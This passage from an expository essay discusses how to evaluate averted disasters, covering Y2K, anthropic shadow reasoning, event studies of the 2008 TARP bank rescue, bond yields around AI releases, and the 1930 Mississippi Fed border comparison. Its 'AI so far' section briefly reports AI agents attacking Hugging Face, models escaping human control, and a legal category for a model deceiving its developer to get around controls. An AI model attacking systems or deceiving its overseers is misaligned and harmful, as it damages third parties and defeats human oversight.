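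The other reply is that countries that did little benefited from fixes that others had paid for. Quiggin doubts this, because the official account had stressed the need to check vast numbers of devices, such as lifts, and checks in one country would not have covered the devices in another. His answer is weaker for software. Once an American supplier had repaired a widely used program, its Italian customers could install the repaired version too. To that extent, Italy received much of the intervention without paying for it, and its quiet New Year does not show what would have happened if nobody had done anything.

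Quiggin also asks why Australia didn't copy Italy, if borrowing worked so well. That is a good question for any one country, and his comparison is evidence that extra spending by one country achieved little. But the comparison doesn't measure the value of the worldwide effort or show what the world should have done, since there would have been nothing to borrow if every country had waited.

His other argument uses the record of 1999 rather than differences between countries. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as systems began to handle dates in the following year. No critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, so Quiggin concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. But by the rule of three, no failures in 35% of the exposure is compatible with up to five or six in the rest, and one of those could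 have been in a hospital or an air traffic control centre. Still, the evidence was enough to rule out the collapse that some people were predicting.

The kind of failure also matters. Before 1 January 2000, more than 70% of American companies surveyed said they had already had glitches from the bug, and the public had noticed almost none of them. That supports Quiggin's view that most organisations could have waited and repaired things as they broke. When he looked back 25 years later in *Y2K*, programmers objected in the comments. One had worked on the laboratory systems that handled tests for millions of patients in Queensland, and had found faults that would have affected them. Quiggin agrees that critical systems needed fixing, but objects to the work on everything else, which extended to checking whether microwave ovens were compliant.

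The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The repairs probably prevented some serious failures in critical systems, but much of the checking elsewhere prevented nothing. Quiggin points out that nobody seriously evaluated the work afterwards in Australia or the United States. Without an evaluation, it is hard to say how much of the money went to work that prevented failures.

### Do survivors see a biased record?

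If a disaster would have killed everyone, anyone who looks back will find that it did not happen, however likely it was. Does that make its absence worthless as evidence?

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people underestimate the risk of events that could wipe out humanity, because only survivors can look back at the record. In their simplest model, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Imagine 1,000 such worlds. An eruption occurs in 500 of them, and people survive it in 50. That leaves 550 worlds with survivors, and only 50 of those, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true probability, 50%, is 5.5 times higher. The deadlier the event, the larger the gap, and for events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and his co-authors say we should place no confidence at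 all in estimates from the historical record.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors in a dangerous world would indeed see fewer eruptions than the real risk implies, but dangerous worlds have very few survivors, so our survival is evidence that we don't live in one.

Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. The chance of an eruption per period might be 1 in 11, the rate in the record, or 1 in 2, which the shadow argument would allow. People are about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if the chance is 1 in 11. Given that they survived, they are about four times as likely to find just one eruption if the chance is 1 in 2, which is the effect that Ćirković and his co-authors describe. Combining the two, the record is about 72 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11. We would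 get the same ratio if we ignored survival and counted eruptions like heads in a run of coin tosses.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. Unlike us, she could have seen humanity die out. But she has the same facts about the Earth's history as we do, so Thomas sees no reason for our estimate to differ from hers. A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that our existence is not ordinary evidence, because we could never have observed the alternative. Thomas concedes that the answer depends on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence. One rival starting point is the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as though they were picked at random from all observers. The essay *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that the shadow fails on that assumption as well.

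Thomas has the stronger argument, since the 5.5-fold figure comes from fixing the true risk in advance, when a real evaluator is still trying to estimate it. But the dispute rarely matters when judging an intervention. Bank panics and cyberattacks leave plenty of survivors, so the shadow doesn't affect their record. Even in this section's opening example, with a disaster that would kill everyone, ten quiet years would leave belief in the safeguard at 33% if the shadow is real and 32% if it is not. The dispute has more effect on the belief that there was little danger, which rises to 49% only if survivors may count their survival as evidence.

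### AI so far

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. Some people think this is because the danger has been close to zero, as in explanation A, and that the safeguards therefore had nothing to avert. Others reply that the incidents of the past year show a real danger, and that safeguards or luck have so far kept the harm small.

Some of those incidents are serious, above all the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They disprove the claim that AI systems never do dangerous things unless told to, but not the more careful claim that such systems still lack the ability to do catastrophic damage, even when they escape human control.

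Woo's questions help show where the two sides differ. Temblor's *To find a Black Swan event, think about the unthinkable* describes how Woo varies a past event's location, energy and timing, and the human response to it. For the attack on Hugging Face, we might imagine that the agents had picked a hospital network, numbered in the thousands or struck during a holiday, or that the company had taken weeks to notice. Imagining worse versions is much easier than estimating how likely each of them was.

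Suppose there are 30 incidents a year. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 26% if one incident in 100 would grow into one, and 0.3% if one in 10,000 would. By the rule of three, 30 incidents without a catastrophe show only that the share of incidents that would become catastrophes is probably below 10%, which fits both rates. So people who agree about what happened in every incident can still differ by a factor of almost a hundred in their estimates of the danger.

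Better records would narrow this range, but the existing ones have large gaps. The public AI Incident Database relies mostly on press reports, so it misses most of what developers catch internally. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but three of its four categories apply only once harm has occurred. The fourth covers a kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

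Even a full list of incidents would be hard to interpret without knowing how much the systems were used and how closely they were monitored. Waymo can divide its crashes by miles driven. A developer would need a similar rate, such as incidents per million hours of work by its agents. It would also need to account for monitoring. Otherwise a company will appear to become more dangerous when it installs better monitoring, and will appear safe if it doesn't look for incidents at all.

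The rule of three also assumes that the trials are alike, but AI systems change within months. A year without a disaster from models that could not break into a company's network does not show that models that can are safe. The sceptics may well be right that no safeguard averted an AI catastrophe in 2023, but that would be little reassurance about 2027.

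## Reading the effect from market prices: event studies

The record of disasters and near misses is of little use when a danger is new. But investors have to judge such dangers in advance, because the value of a bank's bonds, for example, depends on how likely the bank is to fail. An event study is a way to infer an intervention's effect from price movements just before and after its announcement.

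Take a bond that will pay $100 if a bank survives and $40 if it fails. If investors put the chance of failure at 30%, the bond is worth about $82. A rescue that cuts the chance to 10% raises its price to $94. With p0 and p1 again standing for the probability of disaster without and with the intervention, the price rises by

(p0 − p1) × loss = (30% − 10%) × $60 = $12

An evaluator can observe this rise within hours, even if the bank never fails, so the method can be used for disasters that did not occur. But the $12 reflects only what investors expect, and they may be wrong. It is also the product of two unknowns, the fall in the probability of failure and the loss if the bank fails, so an evaluator has to know one to calculate the other. Because investors pay extra for protection against bad times, the probabilities of disaster implied by prices are usually higher than the ones investors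 believe.

### From an announcement to a sum of money

On Monday 13 October 2008, the US government told the heads of the largest banks that it would put $125 billion of capital into them and guarantee their new debt. *Paulson's Gift* (Veronesi and Zingales, 2009) used an event study to estimate the plan's value. Citigroup's shares show how the method works.

The evaluator first chooses an announcement and a window of time around it. The window should open before investors learn of the plan and close once they have had time to react, but a longer window includes more unrelated news. Veronesi and Zingales compared prices on Friday 10 October with prices on Tuesday 14 October. They chose this plan because it was the only part of TARP that took the market by surprise. When investors expect an intervention, part of the price rise happens before the announcement. If they had thought the rescue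 in the bond example was 75% likely, the price would have risen by $9 before the announcement and by only $3 after it.

The next step is to estimate the normal return, which is how the shares would have moved without the plan. Over the previous 21 months, Citigroup's shares had moved by about 1.97% for every 1% movement in the whole market, a ratio economists call beta. The market rose by 11% in the window, so the normal return was about 22%. The shares actually rose by 32%, leaving an abnormal return of about 10%. They had been worth $76.9 billion on the Friday, so the shareholders' gain was about $7.9 billion.

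The last step is to compare the abnormal return with ordinary variation. Option prices on 10 October implied that Citigroup's shares would typically move by about 7% in two days, so chance alone could easily have produced an abnormal return of 10%. Evaluators usually reduce the effect of chance by averaging over many firms or announcements. Averaging over ten banks on the same day helps less, because any other news about banks that weekend would have affected all ten.

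The result can depend on the estimate of the normal return. Veronesi and Zingales estimated betas averaging 2.2 for the ten banks, which implies that their shareholders lost $2.8 billion in total. If the bank shares had normally moved one for one with the market, the same price changes would have implied a gain of about $55 billion.

### Adding the banks' debt

The $2.8 billion loss does not capture the plan's full effect on the banks. Banks run mostly on borrowed money, and new capital protects the lenders first, because it absorbs losses that would otherwise fall on them. An evaluator therefore also needs to know how the value of the debt changed. Bank bonds trade too rarely to give reliable daily prices, so Veronesi and Zingales used credit default swaps, which insure a lender against a borrower's default. Investors traded these contracts heavily by 2008.

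A bank bond with such insurance is about as safe as a government bond, so the two should be worth the same:

bank bond + cost of insuring it = government bond

If the insurance gets $5 cheaper and the government bond keeps its price, the bank bond must be worth $5 more.

| Firm | Yearly cost of insuring $100 of debt, 10 October | Same, 14 October | Gain to long-term debt ($bn) | Gain to ordinary shares ($bn) |
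|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | $13.01 | $4.27 | 51.6 | 11.0 |
| Citigroup | $3.42 | $1.45 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| Goldman Sachs | $5.40 | $2.02 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
| Merrill Lynch | $3.98 | $1.83 | 13.0 | −2.8 |
| JP Morgan | $1.63 | $0.88 | 3.6 | −33.6 |
| GE Capital (outside the plan) | $5.90 | $4.66 | | |

The table includes GE Capital because insurance also got cheaper for other firms that weekend, when European governments were organising their own rescues. GE Capital was the largest financial firm outside the plan, and its insurance cost fell by 21%. Veronesi and Zingales assumed that the banks' costs would also have fallen by 21% without the plan, and counted only the fall beyond that as the plan's effect.

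By this estimate, the banks' debt rose in value by about $120 billion, and all the claims on the banks together rose by $130 billion. The plan cost taxpayers between $21 billion and $44 billion, largely because the government paid $125 billion for shares and options worth only $89 billion to $112 billion. That leaves a net benefit of between $86 billion and $109 billion.

More than half of this net benefit comes from one bank, Morgan Stanley. Its shares more than doubled during the window, but in the same period the Japanese group Mitsubishi confirmed that it would invest $9 billion in the bank. Nobody can tell how much of the jump was due to Mitsubishi and how much to the government. Without Morgan Stanley, the net benefit falls to between $25 billion and $46 billion.

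A more serious problem is that if the plan calmed the whole financial system, it also made GE Capital safer, and the comparison subtracts that improvement from the estimated benefit. Veronesi and Zingales got a slightly larger benefit when they used an index of 125 firms instead of GE Capital, but the index has the same problem. They say they cannot estimate the effect on the system as a whole, so the $130 billion leaves out most of what people argue about when they ask whether the rescue prevented a depression.

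Part of the gain may also have come from investors expecting further rescues. In Chicago Booth's *Paulson's Gift*, an article about the study, Zingales says that the plan's results strengthen the belief that the government won't let large banks fail. Investors who expect more help later will pay more for a bank's debt today. The event study counts that higher price as value created, although taxpayers would pay for the help.

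Investors can also misjudge an intervention, or new problems can outweigh its benefits. Citigroup's shares fell from more than $18 on 14 October to $3.77 on 21 November, and the government had to rescue the bank again.

### What a bankruptcy would have destroyed

JP Morgan's shareholders lost heavily while Morgan Stanley's gained, and Veronesi and Zingales used such differences to work out where the value came from. They argue that the plan created value by stopping a run, in which lenders refuse to renew short-term loans because they fear other lenders will refuse too.

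The price of insurance on a bank's debt depends on how many years it covers, so comparing prices for different periods shows when investors expect trouble. Normally a bank is less likely to fail in the coming year than in the year after, because more can change over a longer time. A bank that faces a run is in most danger right away. On 10 October, prices implied that the coming year was riskier than the year after for Citigroup, Wachovia and the three former investment banks (Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch). The difference in risk between the two years, which measures the danger of a run, accounted for 92% of the variation in gains among the eight banks with data.

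Veronesi and Zingales then related each bank's gain to the fall in its probability of bankruptcy, added up over future years with later years counting for less. The line that fitted best was

gain (as a share of the bank's value) = −2.5% + 22% × fall in probability of bankruptcy

This is the bond formula from the start of the section, with the fall in probability taken from insurance prices so that the evaluator can solve for the loss. Bankruptcy would have destroyed 22% of a bank's enterprise value, the combined value of its debt and shares. The −2.5% would be the value lost by having the government as a part-owner, since it may interfere in how the bank lends and pays its staff. By this equation, a bank whose probability of bankruptcy fell by 30 percentage points gained about 4%, and one whose probability fell by 5 points lost about 1.4%. JP Morgan had been in little danger, so it bore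 the cost of the plan and got little of the benefit. It may also have lost the chance to buy failing rivals cheaply.

The 22% estimate is plausible, since most of the studies that Veronesi and Zingales cite for other industries put the cost of financial distress at between 10% and 30% of a firm's value. But it is based on eight banks, and the one that most influences the fitted line is Morgan Stanley, whose price also reflected the Mitsubishi deal. The insurance prices also determine both the fall in probability and most of the gain in value, so the method itself creates part of the relationship between them. The finding that the banks in most danger of a run gained most is more reliable, because that measure of danger uses only prices from before the announcement.

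### How the verdict changed

Veronesi and Zingales at first reached the opposite conclusion. They found that the plan created no value in their 3 November 2008 version, and they were harsher still in the December 2008 draft. They judged the plan a success in the October 2009 version.

| Version | Gain to the banks' investors ($bn) | Cost to taxpayers ($bn) | Net benefit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | 133 | 112 to 135 | −2 to 21 |
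| December 2008 | 109 | 112 to 135 | −26 to −3 |
| October 2009 | 131 | 25 to 47 | 84 to 107 |
| December 2009 | 130 | 21 to 44 | 86 to 109 |

The estimated gain varied with the method, but the conclusion depended on the cost, and almost all of the change in cost came from the government's guarantee of new bank debt. Veronesi and Zingales valued this guarantee at $99 billion in their December 2008 draft and at $11 billion a year later. According to a footnote in the final version, they had first assumed that the guarantee covered all new debt, then found on a careful reading of the programme's rules that it covered only unsecured debt, which has no collateral behind it.

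Morgan Stanley had $194 billion of short-term debt, but only $14 billion of it was unsecured. The government would guarantee up to 125% of that unsecured debt, or about $18 billion. Insuring $100 of this debt cost $4.90 a year on the market, while the government charged $0.75, so the bank saved about $0.7 billion a year, or $2.1 billion over three years. The earlier draft put the saving at $50 billion.

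If we put the old $99 billion back into the final version, the net benefit drops to between −$2 billion and $21 billion, which is where the first version began. The reading of a single clause therefore determined whether the plan looked like a failure or a success. In the December draft, Veronesi and Zingales gave plausible reasons why the plan might have added no value, for instance that it had failed to relieve the banks of their old debts, but the result they were explaining came from an error.

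So an event study measures at most the gain from an intervention. Working out what the government gave away takes a close reading of the terms. A guarantee is especially easy to misprice because it can end up costing nothing if no bank fails, but Veronesi and Zingales point out that the government still bore a risk on the day it made the promise. In the December 2008 draft, they estimated that Citigroup's second rescue produced a gain of $44 billion at a cost of $60 billion. Most of that cost was a guarantee on $306 billion of mortgage assets, and their estimate of its value depended on how much they assumed the price of those assets would swing.

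### Which announcement caused the panic?

In October 2008 the evaluator at least had a single surprise announcement and two trading days to study. In the weeks before, many more events happened close together. In *The Financial Crisis and the Policy Responses* (2009), the Stanford economist John Taylor asked what had turned the strains of 2007 into a panic, and whether letting Lehman Brothers fail was to blame. He tracked the gap between the rate at which banks lend to each other for three months and the overnight rate that markets expect over the same period. Like the TED spread, this gap widens when banks distrust one another.

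The gap had been between 0.5 and 1 percentage point for about a year. It rose a little on 15 September, the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy, and slipped back the next day. By the end of that week it was higher, but not far outside its earlier range. On 23 September, Paulson and Bernanke presented TARP to a Senate committee with a two-and-a-half-page draft law that didn't mention oversight. The gap then climbed to 3.5 points over the next three weeks. Taylor concludes that blaming Lehman is questionable. He finds it plausible that the plan itself drove the panic, by showing that conditions were worse than people had thought and that nobody knew whom the government would save.

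Mishkin uses the TED spread for the same weeks. It had tripled by 17 September, then fell by a percentage point before climbing again. He puts great weight on the collapse of AIG and the run on the Reserve Primary Fund, both on 16 September. Like Taylor, he also thinks that the flimsy TARP proposal and the fight over it in Congress damaged confidence in the government, but the two disagree about how much harm the first few days did.

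Part of that difference comes from the choice of price. Both spreads start from the same interbank rate, but the TED spread subtracts the rate on government bills, while Taylor's measure subtracts the expected overnight rate. When frightened investors rush to buy government bills, the bill rate falls and the TED spread jumps, even if banks charge each other no more than before. That probably explains much of the jump on 17 September, which reflected fear among investors in general more than among banks.

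The timing also can't separate the effects of Lehman and TARP as clearly as Taylor needs. His argument works only if markets absorbed the news about Lehman within a few days. But he stresses that nobody knew which banks held the bad mortgage securities, and in such a market the damage from a large failure takes time to appear. The run on money market funds, which Lehman's debt had set off, continued into October. A spread that kept rising after 23 September is consistent with both a slow reaction to Lehman and a quick reaction to TARP.

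Prices can also fall after a rescue that helps, because announcing it reveals how worried officials are. If investors at first put the chance of failure at 10%, the earlier bond that pays $100 or $40 is worth $94. The government then announces a rescue, and investors learn that the chance was really 50% and is now 20%. The price falls to $88. The rescue has added $18, since the bond would be worth only $70 without it, but an event study records a loss of $6.

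Mishkin cites an event study by Yacine Aït-Sahalia and colleagues, which found that comprehensive rescues of the banking system lowered the extra interest that banks charged one another, while one-off rescues of single banks raised it. Mishkin's explanation is that investors take a one-off rescue as a sign that things are worse than they had thought.

Taylor's evidence shows that the TARP announcement failed to calm the markets, but not that it made them worse, because the spread might have climbed further if the government had proposed nothing. His milder claim, that confusion about the rules added to the fear, is better supported. In a survey that November, 94% of securities firms and banks said it was unclear how TARP would operate.

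### What prices leave out when the danger is AI

An announcement about AI safety is likely to have the same double meaning. When a developer pauses training because a model has escaped its controls, investors learn about the pause and the escape together. If the developer's shares fall, the cause might be lost sales, a greater danger than investors had assumed, or both.

Share prices also leave out harm to anyone who doesn't own the shares. For example, a company worth $200 billion might have an AI system that could do $2 trillion of damage to other people. A safeguard that cuts the probability of this damage by one percentage point averts $20 billion of expected harm. The shareholders can't lose more than their $200 billion, so the safeguard is worth at most $2 billion to them. If it costs the company $3 billion in sales, the share price should fall, although the world as a whole is $17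 billion better off.

The risk of human extinction is even harder to infer from prices, because no asset, including a bet on extinction, is worth anything to its owner afterwards. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows that comparing assets does not solve this problem. If two assets pay out in the same year, extinction before then makes both worthless, so the ratio of their prices gives no information about how likely extinction is.

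Interest rates might carry some. People who doubt that they will be alive in thirty years have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect to be much richer also save less, because extra money will matter less to them later. In a simple model of this kind, the yearly yield on a safe long-term bond is roughly

yield = impatience + 2 × expected growth + yearly probability of extinction − an allowance for uncertainty

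The 2 is an assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Uncertainty lowers the yield because people save more when they are unsure of their future income. The extinction term also covers the opposite extreme, a world so abundant that extra money has no value.

Andrews and Farboodi examined yields on American government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They seemed to start falling before the releases, perhaps because some outside experts had the models early. Many of the six-week windows overlap, so Andrews and Farboodi used regressions to allow for this. They also compared the release dates with dates picked at random from the same year, and found that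 at many maturities chance would rarely produce falls this large.

If the model is right, the average release led investors to lower their forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Either would be a strange reaction to progress in AI. In the first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors had lowered one or both. The July 2026 version gives several other explanations without settling on one. The gains from AI may go mainly to rich households, which save a large share of their income and so push yields down. Or, as the economist Howard Kung and colleagues have suggested, AI may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether lower yields must mean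 bad news for growth.

The result also depends on which events are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found that yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases. The effect of all AI releases together may therefore be smaller than the closed ones suggest. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add releases from Meta and DeepSeek, but an average over mostly closed releases could hide a different response to the few open ones.

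These studies give fair evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but they are a poor guide to whether a safeguard works. A law that made extinction less likely would lower yields, but so would one that only slowed growth. The effect would also be small. If a law halved a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, yields would fall by 0.05 percentage points, about as much as they move on many ordinary days.

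### Forecasts as a substitute

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets avoid some of these problems, because their questions can be about the harm itself. Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a platform that combines many people's forecasts. They counted a release as good news for AI progress if the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around that date, and as bad news if it moved later. Yields fell mainly around the good-news releases. They did not rise around the others, which is puzzling if those really were bad news. On some other Metaculus questions, such as whether AI with human-level intelligence would exist before 2040, even the "bad" releases seem to have made forecasters more confident of progress. The same release can therefore count as good news on one reasonable question about the technology and bad news on another.

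An evaluator could treat a forecast like a price and measure how far it moves when a developer announces a safeguard. As with prices, the forecast may barely move if forecasters expected the announcement, and it may get worse if the announcement reveals that the danger is greater than they thought. Forecasts of extinction remain unreliable because nobody would be left to credit a forecaster who predicted it correctly. It is better to ask about a surrogate outcome, a measurable event that stands in for the harm of interest, such as an AI system carrying out a cyberattack within two years that does more than $1 billion of damage.

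Forecasters can estimate the probability of such an attack if a law passes and if it doesn't, but the difference may not be the law's effect, because legislators are more likely to act when the danger is high. Accurate forecasters may therefore give a higher probability if the law passes than if it fails, even when the law halves the risk. Intervening looked dangerous for the same reason when officials did it only in tense periods.

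A close vote helps separate the effect of a law from the effect of the alarm that led to it. If nobody knows in the morning whether a law will pass, and it passes by a single vote that evening, the result is a surprise, but the danger from AI has barely changed during the day. Most of the change in the forecast over those hours therefore comes from the law, though it is still only an opinion about what the law will do.

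## Comparing places and firms that were treated differently

Prices and forecasts measure what people expect an intervention to do. To learn what it did, an evaluator can look for a comparison group of similar places or firms that did not receive it. The two groups are rarely alike to begin with, so economists usually compare how much each one changed, a method called difference-in-differences.

### Subtracting one change from another

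Suppose a city puts new street lights in one neighbourhood, East, and none in another, West. It then counts burglaries:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| East (new lights) | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| West (no new lights) | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| Difference | 40 | 10 | −30 |

Difference-in-differences uses the change in West to estimate what would have happened in East without the lights. Burglaries in West rose by 20, so East would have gone from 100 to 120. It had 90, so the lights prevented 30. Comparing East only with its own previous year would give 10. Comparing East with West only in the year after might suggest that the lights are useless, because East still has more burglaries.

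This works only if burglaries in both neighbourhoods would have risen by the same amount without the lights, an assumption known as parallel trends. Nobody can test it directly, because it concerns what would have happened, but an evaluator can check whether burglaries in the two neighbourhoods changed by similar amounts in earlier years. The estimate also depends on assuming the same rise in number rather than in percentage. Burglaries in West rose by a third. If they would also have risen by a third in East, to 133, then the lights prevented 43.

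This method can mislead when the places that get help differ from the others in ways that affect the outcome, a problem called selection. For example, the city may have chosen East because it had just had a bad year. If East normally has 80 burglaries, its count would probably have fallen back towards 80 without the lights. Adding the general rise of 20 brings the expected count to 100, so the lights would have prevented only 10 burglaries.

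The other threat is spillover, an effect of the intervention on places that did not receive it. Suppose the lights moved 10 burglaries from East to West. Without the lights, West would have had 70, a rise of 10, and East would have had 110 after the same rise. The lights then removed 20 burglaries from East but added 10 to West, so they prevented 10 across the city. Or the lights may have scared burglars away from both neighbourhoods. If West would have had 90 burglaries without them, East would have had 130, and the lights prevented 50 across the city. The same table is therefore consistent with the lights having prevented 10 burglaries, 30 (with no spillover) or 50.

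### A border through Mississippi

Selection is a serious problem in evaluating bank rescues, because officials usually help the banks in most trouble. *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression* (Richardson and Troost, 2009) examines a case in which help depended on a bank's location. The Federal Reserve has twelve regional banks, which in 1930 had considerable freedom over their lending. The Fed's organisers had split Mississippi across the middle, putting the southern half in the Atlanta district and the northern half in the St. Louis district.

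The Atlanta Fed believed in lending freely during a panic, so that sound banks would not fail merely because they ran out of cash. The St. Louis Fed believed that credit should shrink in a recession, and when it did lend, it required $2 of a bank's most liquid assets as collateral for every $1 of cash. Both policies were older than the Depression, and Mississippi was a small part of each district, so neither Fed had chosen its policy in response to conditions there. The difference in policy was therefore close to exogenous, a condition that rescues usually don't meet.

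District borders divided several other states. Richardson and Troost (2006), in an earlier version of the study with the same title, explain why they preferred Mississippi. In Tennessee, the two sides had different industries, and the collapse that began the panic happened on the Atlanta side. In Connecticut and New Jersey, the border separated New York City's suburbs from the rest of the state. In Mississippi, both sides grew cotton and had the same state banking law and examiners.

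The panic began in Tennessee on 7 November 1930, when the financial firm Caldwell and Company failed. Over the next three weeks, the Atlanta bank increased its total credit to its member banks by more than $8.1 million, while the St. Louis bank's credit fell by more than $11.8 million. Mississippi stayed calm until 19 December, when the state closed three banks. Runs spread across the state within a week, and deposits fell by nearly 30%.

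In July 1929 the Atlanta half had 141 banks and the St. Louis half had 169. The table gives the share that suspended operations each year, meaning they closed for at least one business day, whether or not they reopened.

| Year beginning in July | Atlanta half | St. Louis half | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 7.1% | 3.0% | Different policies, no panic yet |
| 1930 | 14.2% | 39.5% | Different policies, panic |
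| 1931 | 14.9% | 11.8% | Similar policies |
| 1932 | 7.5% | 7.9% | Similar policies |

The suspension rate rose by 7.1 percentage points in the Atlanta half and by 36.5 in the St. Louis half, so the difference-in-differences estimate is that the lending reduced the rate by 29.4 points. Without the lending, about 44% of the banks in the Atlanta half would have suspended instead of 14%. That half had 127 banks by July 1930, so the lending prevented about 37 suspensions.

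The exact figure depends on the starting point. Some banks in the Atlanta half suspended in the first year because the main employers in two towns closed. If those closures were a one-off, it is better to compare the two halves in the panic year alone, which gives a gap of 25.3 points, or 32 banks. Assuming that both halves' suspension rates would have grown by the same percentage makes no sense here, because the St. Louis rate rose thirteenfold, and the same rise would have closed more than 90% of the banks in the Atlanta half.

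Many suspended banks soon reopened. The share that closed permanently stayed at 7.1% in the Atlanta half but rose from 2.4% to 18.6% in the other half, so the lending prevented about 21 permanent closures.

These rates can also go into the formula for an averted disaster, with a p0 of 44% and a p1 of 14%. For any given bank in the Atlanta half that stayed open all year, there is about a one in three chance that the lending saved it. Evaluators rarely have such good evidence for p0, but even here they cannot tell which banks the lending saved.

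### Could something else explain the gap?

Richardson and Troost also estimated each bank's risk day by day, allowing for its cash, its capital and its county's economy. On average, 1.74 of every thousand Mississippi banks got into serious trouble on each day of the crisis. They estimate that the figure would have been 2.43 without Atlanta's lending and 0.11 without the panic. Across six versions of the model, the lending lowered a bank's risk over the whole crisis by 28 to 37 percentage points. The 28-point estimate comes from the version limited to counties near the border, where conditions on the two sides were most alike.

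The years after the panic help test whether banks in the south were simply stronger. If they were, they should have kept their advantage after July 1931, when the St. Louis bank dropped its opposition to intervention and made borrowing easier. Instead, the gap disappeared. Any hidden cause would therefore have had to begin in December 1930, end by early March 1931 and stop at the district border. Richardson and Troost searched seven newspapers and bank examiners' records for such a cause and found none.

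The condition of the failed banks also fits their explanation. Examiners rated the assets as good at 37 of the 67 banks that suspended during the panic in the St. Louis half, but at only 3 of 12 in the Atlanta half. We would expect this difference if sound banks in the north were failing for lack of cash while similar banks in the south could borrow it.

Spillovers are harder to rule out. Savers in the north might have moved their money to the safer south, weakening northern banks and exaggerating the effect of the lending. That should have hurt northern banks near the border most, but they lost fewer deposits than those farther away. Atlanta's cash may also have reassured people just across the border, in which case the comparison understates the lending's effect.

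The comparison's main weakness is that it relies on only one border and one panic. Runs spread from bank to bank, so 300 banks provide much less evidence than 300 separate experiments would. The statistical tests allow for repeated observations of the same bank but not for this contagion, so the results are less certain than they look.

### Lending and trade

Bank lending also fell less in the Atlanta half. Between 1929 and 1933, the number of wholesale firms fell by 18.1% there and 34.7% in the St. Louis half, while wholesale sales fell by 57.7% and 65.9% respectively. If sales in the Atlanta half had fallen as steeply as in the St. Louis half, they would have been about $11.5 million lower in 1933. That is a substantial benefit, but small next to the $81 million in yearly sales that the Atlanta half still lost.

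Richardson and Troost then compared counties within the state. Each dollar of loans at banks that the panic closed permanently was associated with a drop of about $4 in yearly wholesale trade. That size is plausible because wholesalers' loans lasted about 90 days, so a dollar of lending could finance about four dollars of trade in a year. Bank failures at other times were not clearly connected with the fall in trade, which suggests that the panic did more than reflect a decline already under way.

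Counting only failed banks may leave out much of the harm. Mitchener and Richardson, in *Bank Lending and Deposit Crunches during the Great Depression*, found that surviving banks across the country also cut their lending when depositors withdrew money in a panic. They attribute about a third of the fall in bank lending between 1929 and 1932 to these cuts, more than twice the share they attribute to bank failures. In Mississippi, cuts by surviving banks had no clear link with wholesale trade, so it is uncertain how much they hurt business.

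### The rest of the Atlanta border

One way to test the Mississippi result is to look for it elsewhere. *Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression* (Jalil 2012) compared 356 counties within 50 miles of the Atlanta district's border, which had 1,461 banks in total. The four districts across that border, like St. Louis, did little to help banks in trouble.

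Jalil estimates that being in the Atlanta district lowered the share of banks suspending by 7.4 percentage points in 1929 and 4.4 points in 1930. Dividing effects like these by the usual suspension rate in each region gives a reduction of 32% to 42%, or up to 48% if counties in the part of Tennessee where Caldwell collapsed are left out. There is a good reason to leave them out, since the shock fell on the Atlanta side, but dropping an area where the treated banks did badly will always make a treatment look better.

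A more troubling problem is that Jalil finds the largest effect in 1929, a year before the great panic. In his data, 22% of banks on the St. Louis side of the Mississippi counties near the border suspended in 1929. In Richardson and Troost's records, only 3% of banks in the whole St. Louis half of the state suspended in the year from July 1929. The periods overlap only partly and the areas differ, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the dates in one of the two sources. Jalil's study makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to Mississippi, but its figures for single years deserve less trust.

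From 1931, Jalil finds no clear difference across the border. In Mississippi, this may be because St. Louis had adopted Atlanta's approach, so both sides were getting the treatment. But Jalil notes that the other districts had not adopted it, and thinks it more likely that many banks were by then insolvent (they owed more than they owned), so extra cash could no longer save them. A comparison that finds no difference can therefore mean either that the intervention had stopped working or that both sides were receiving it.

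Jalil goes too far in saying that his estimates must be lower bounds because Atlanta's actions would also have calmed depositors across the border. If savers moved money into the Atlanta district, the estimates would be too high. The deposit records are evidence against this in Mississippi, but Jalil does not report a similar check for the rest of the border.

### The Tampa panic of 1929

The Atlanta bank had used its policy in Florida the year before. In April 1929, inspectors found Mediterranean fruit flies in the state's citrus groves. The authorities destroyed crops and restricted shipments, and depositors began to worry about banks that had lent to growers. On 17 July, Citizens Bank in Tampa closed. Within 48 hours, 18 banks had shut, or 8% of all banks in the state.

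The Atlanta bank flew $1 million in cash to Tampa that day and sent another $5 million the next morning. Its deputy governor promised enough money to pay every depositor of the two large banks still facing runs. Tellers stacked the cash where customers could see it, and by 20 July the run was over. Carlson, Mitchener and Richardson (2010), in *Arresting Banking Panics*, call the episode a forgotten panic because historians had largely neglected it.

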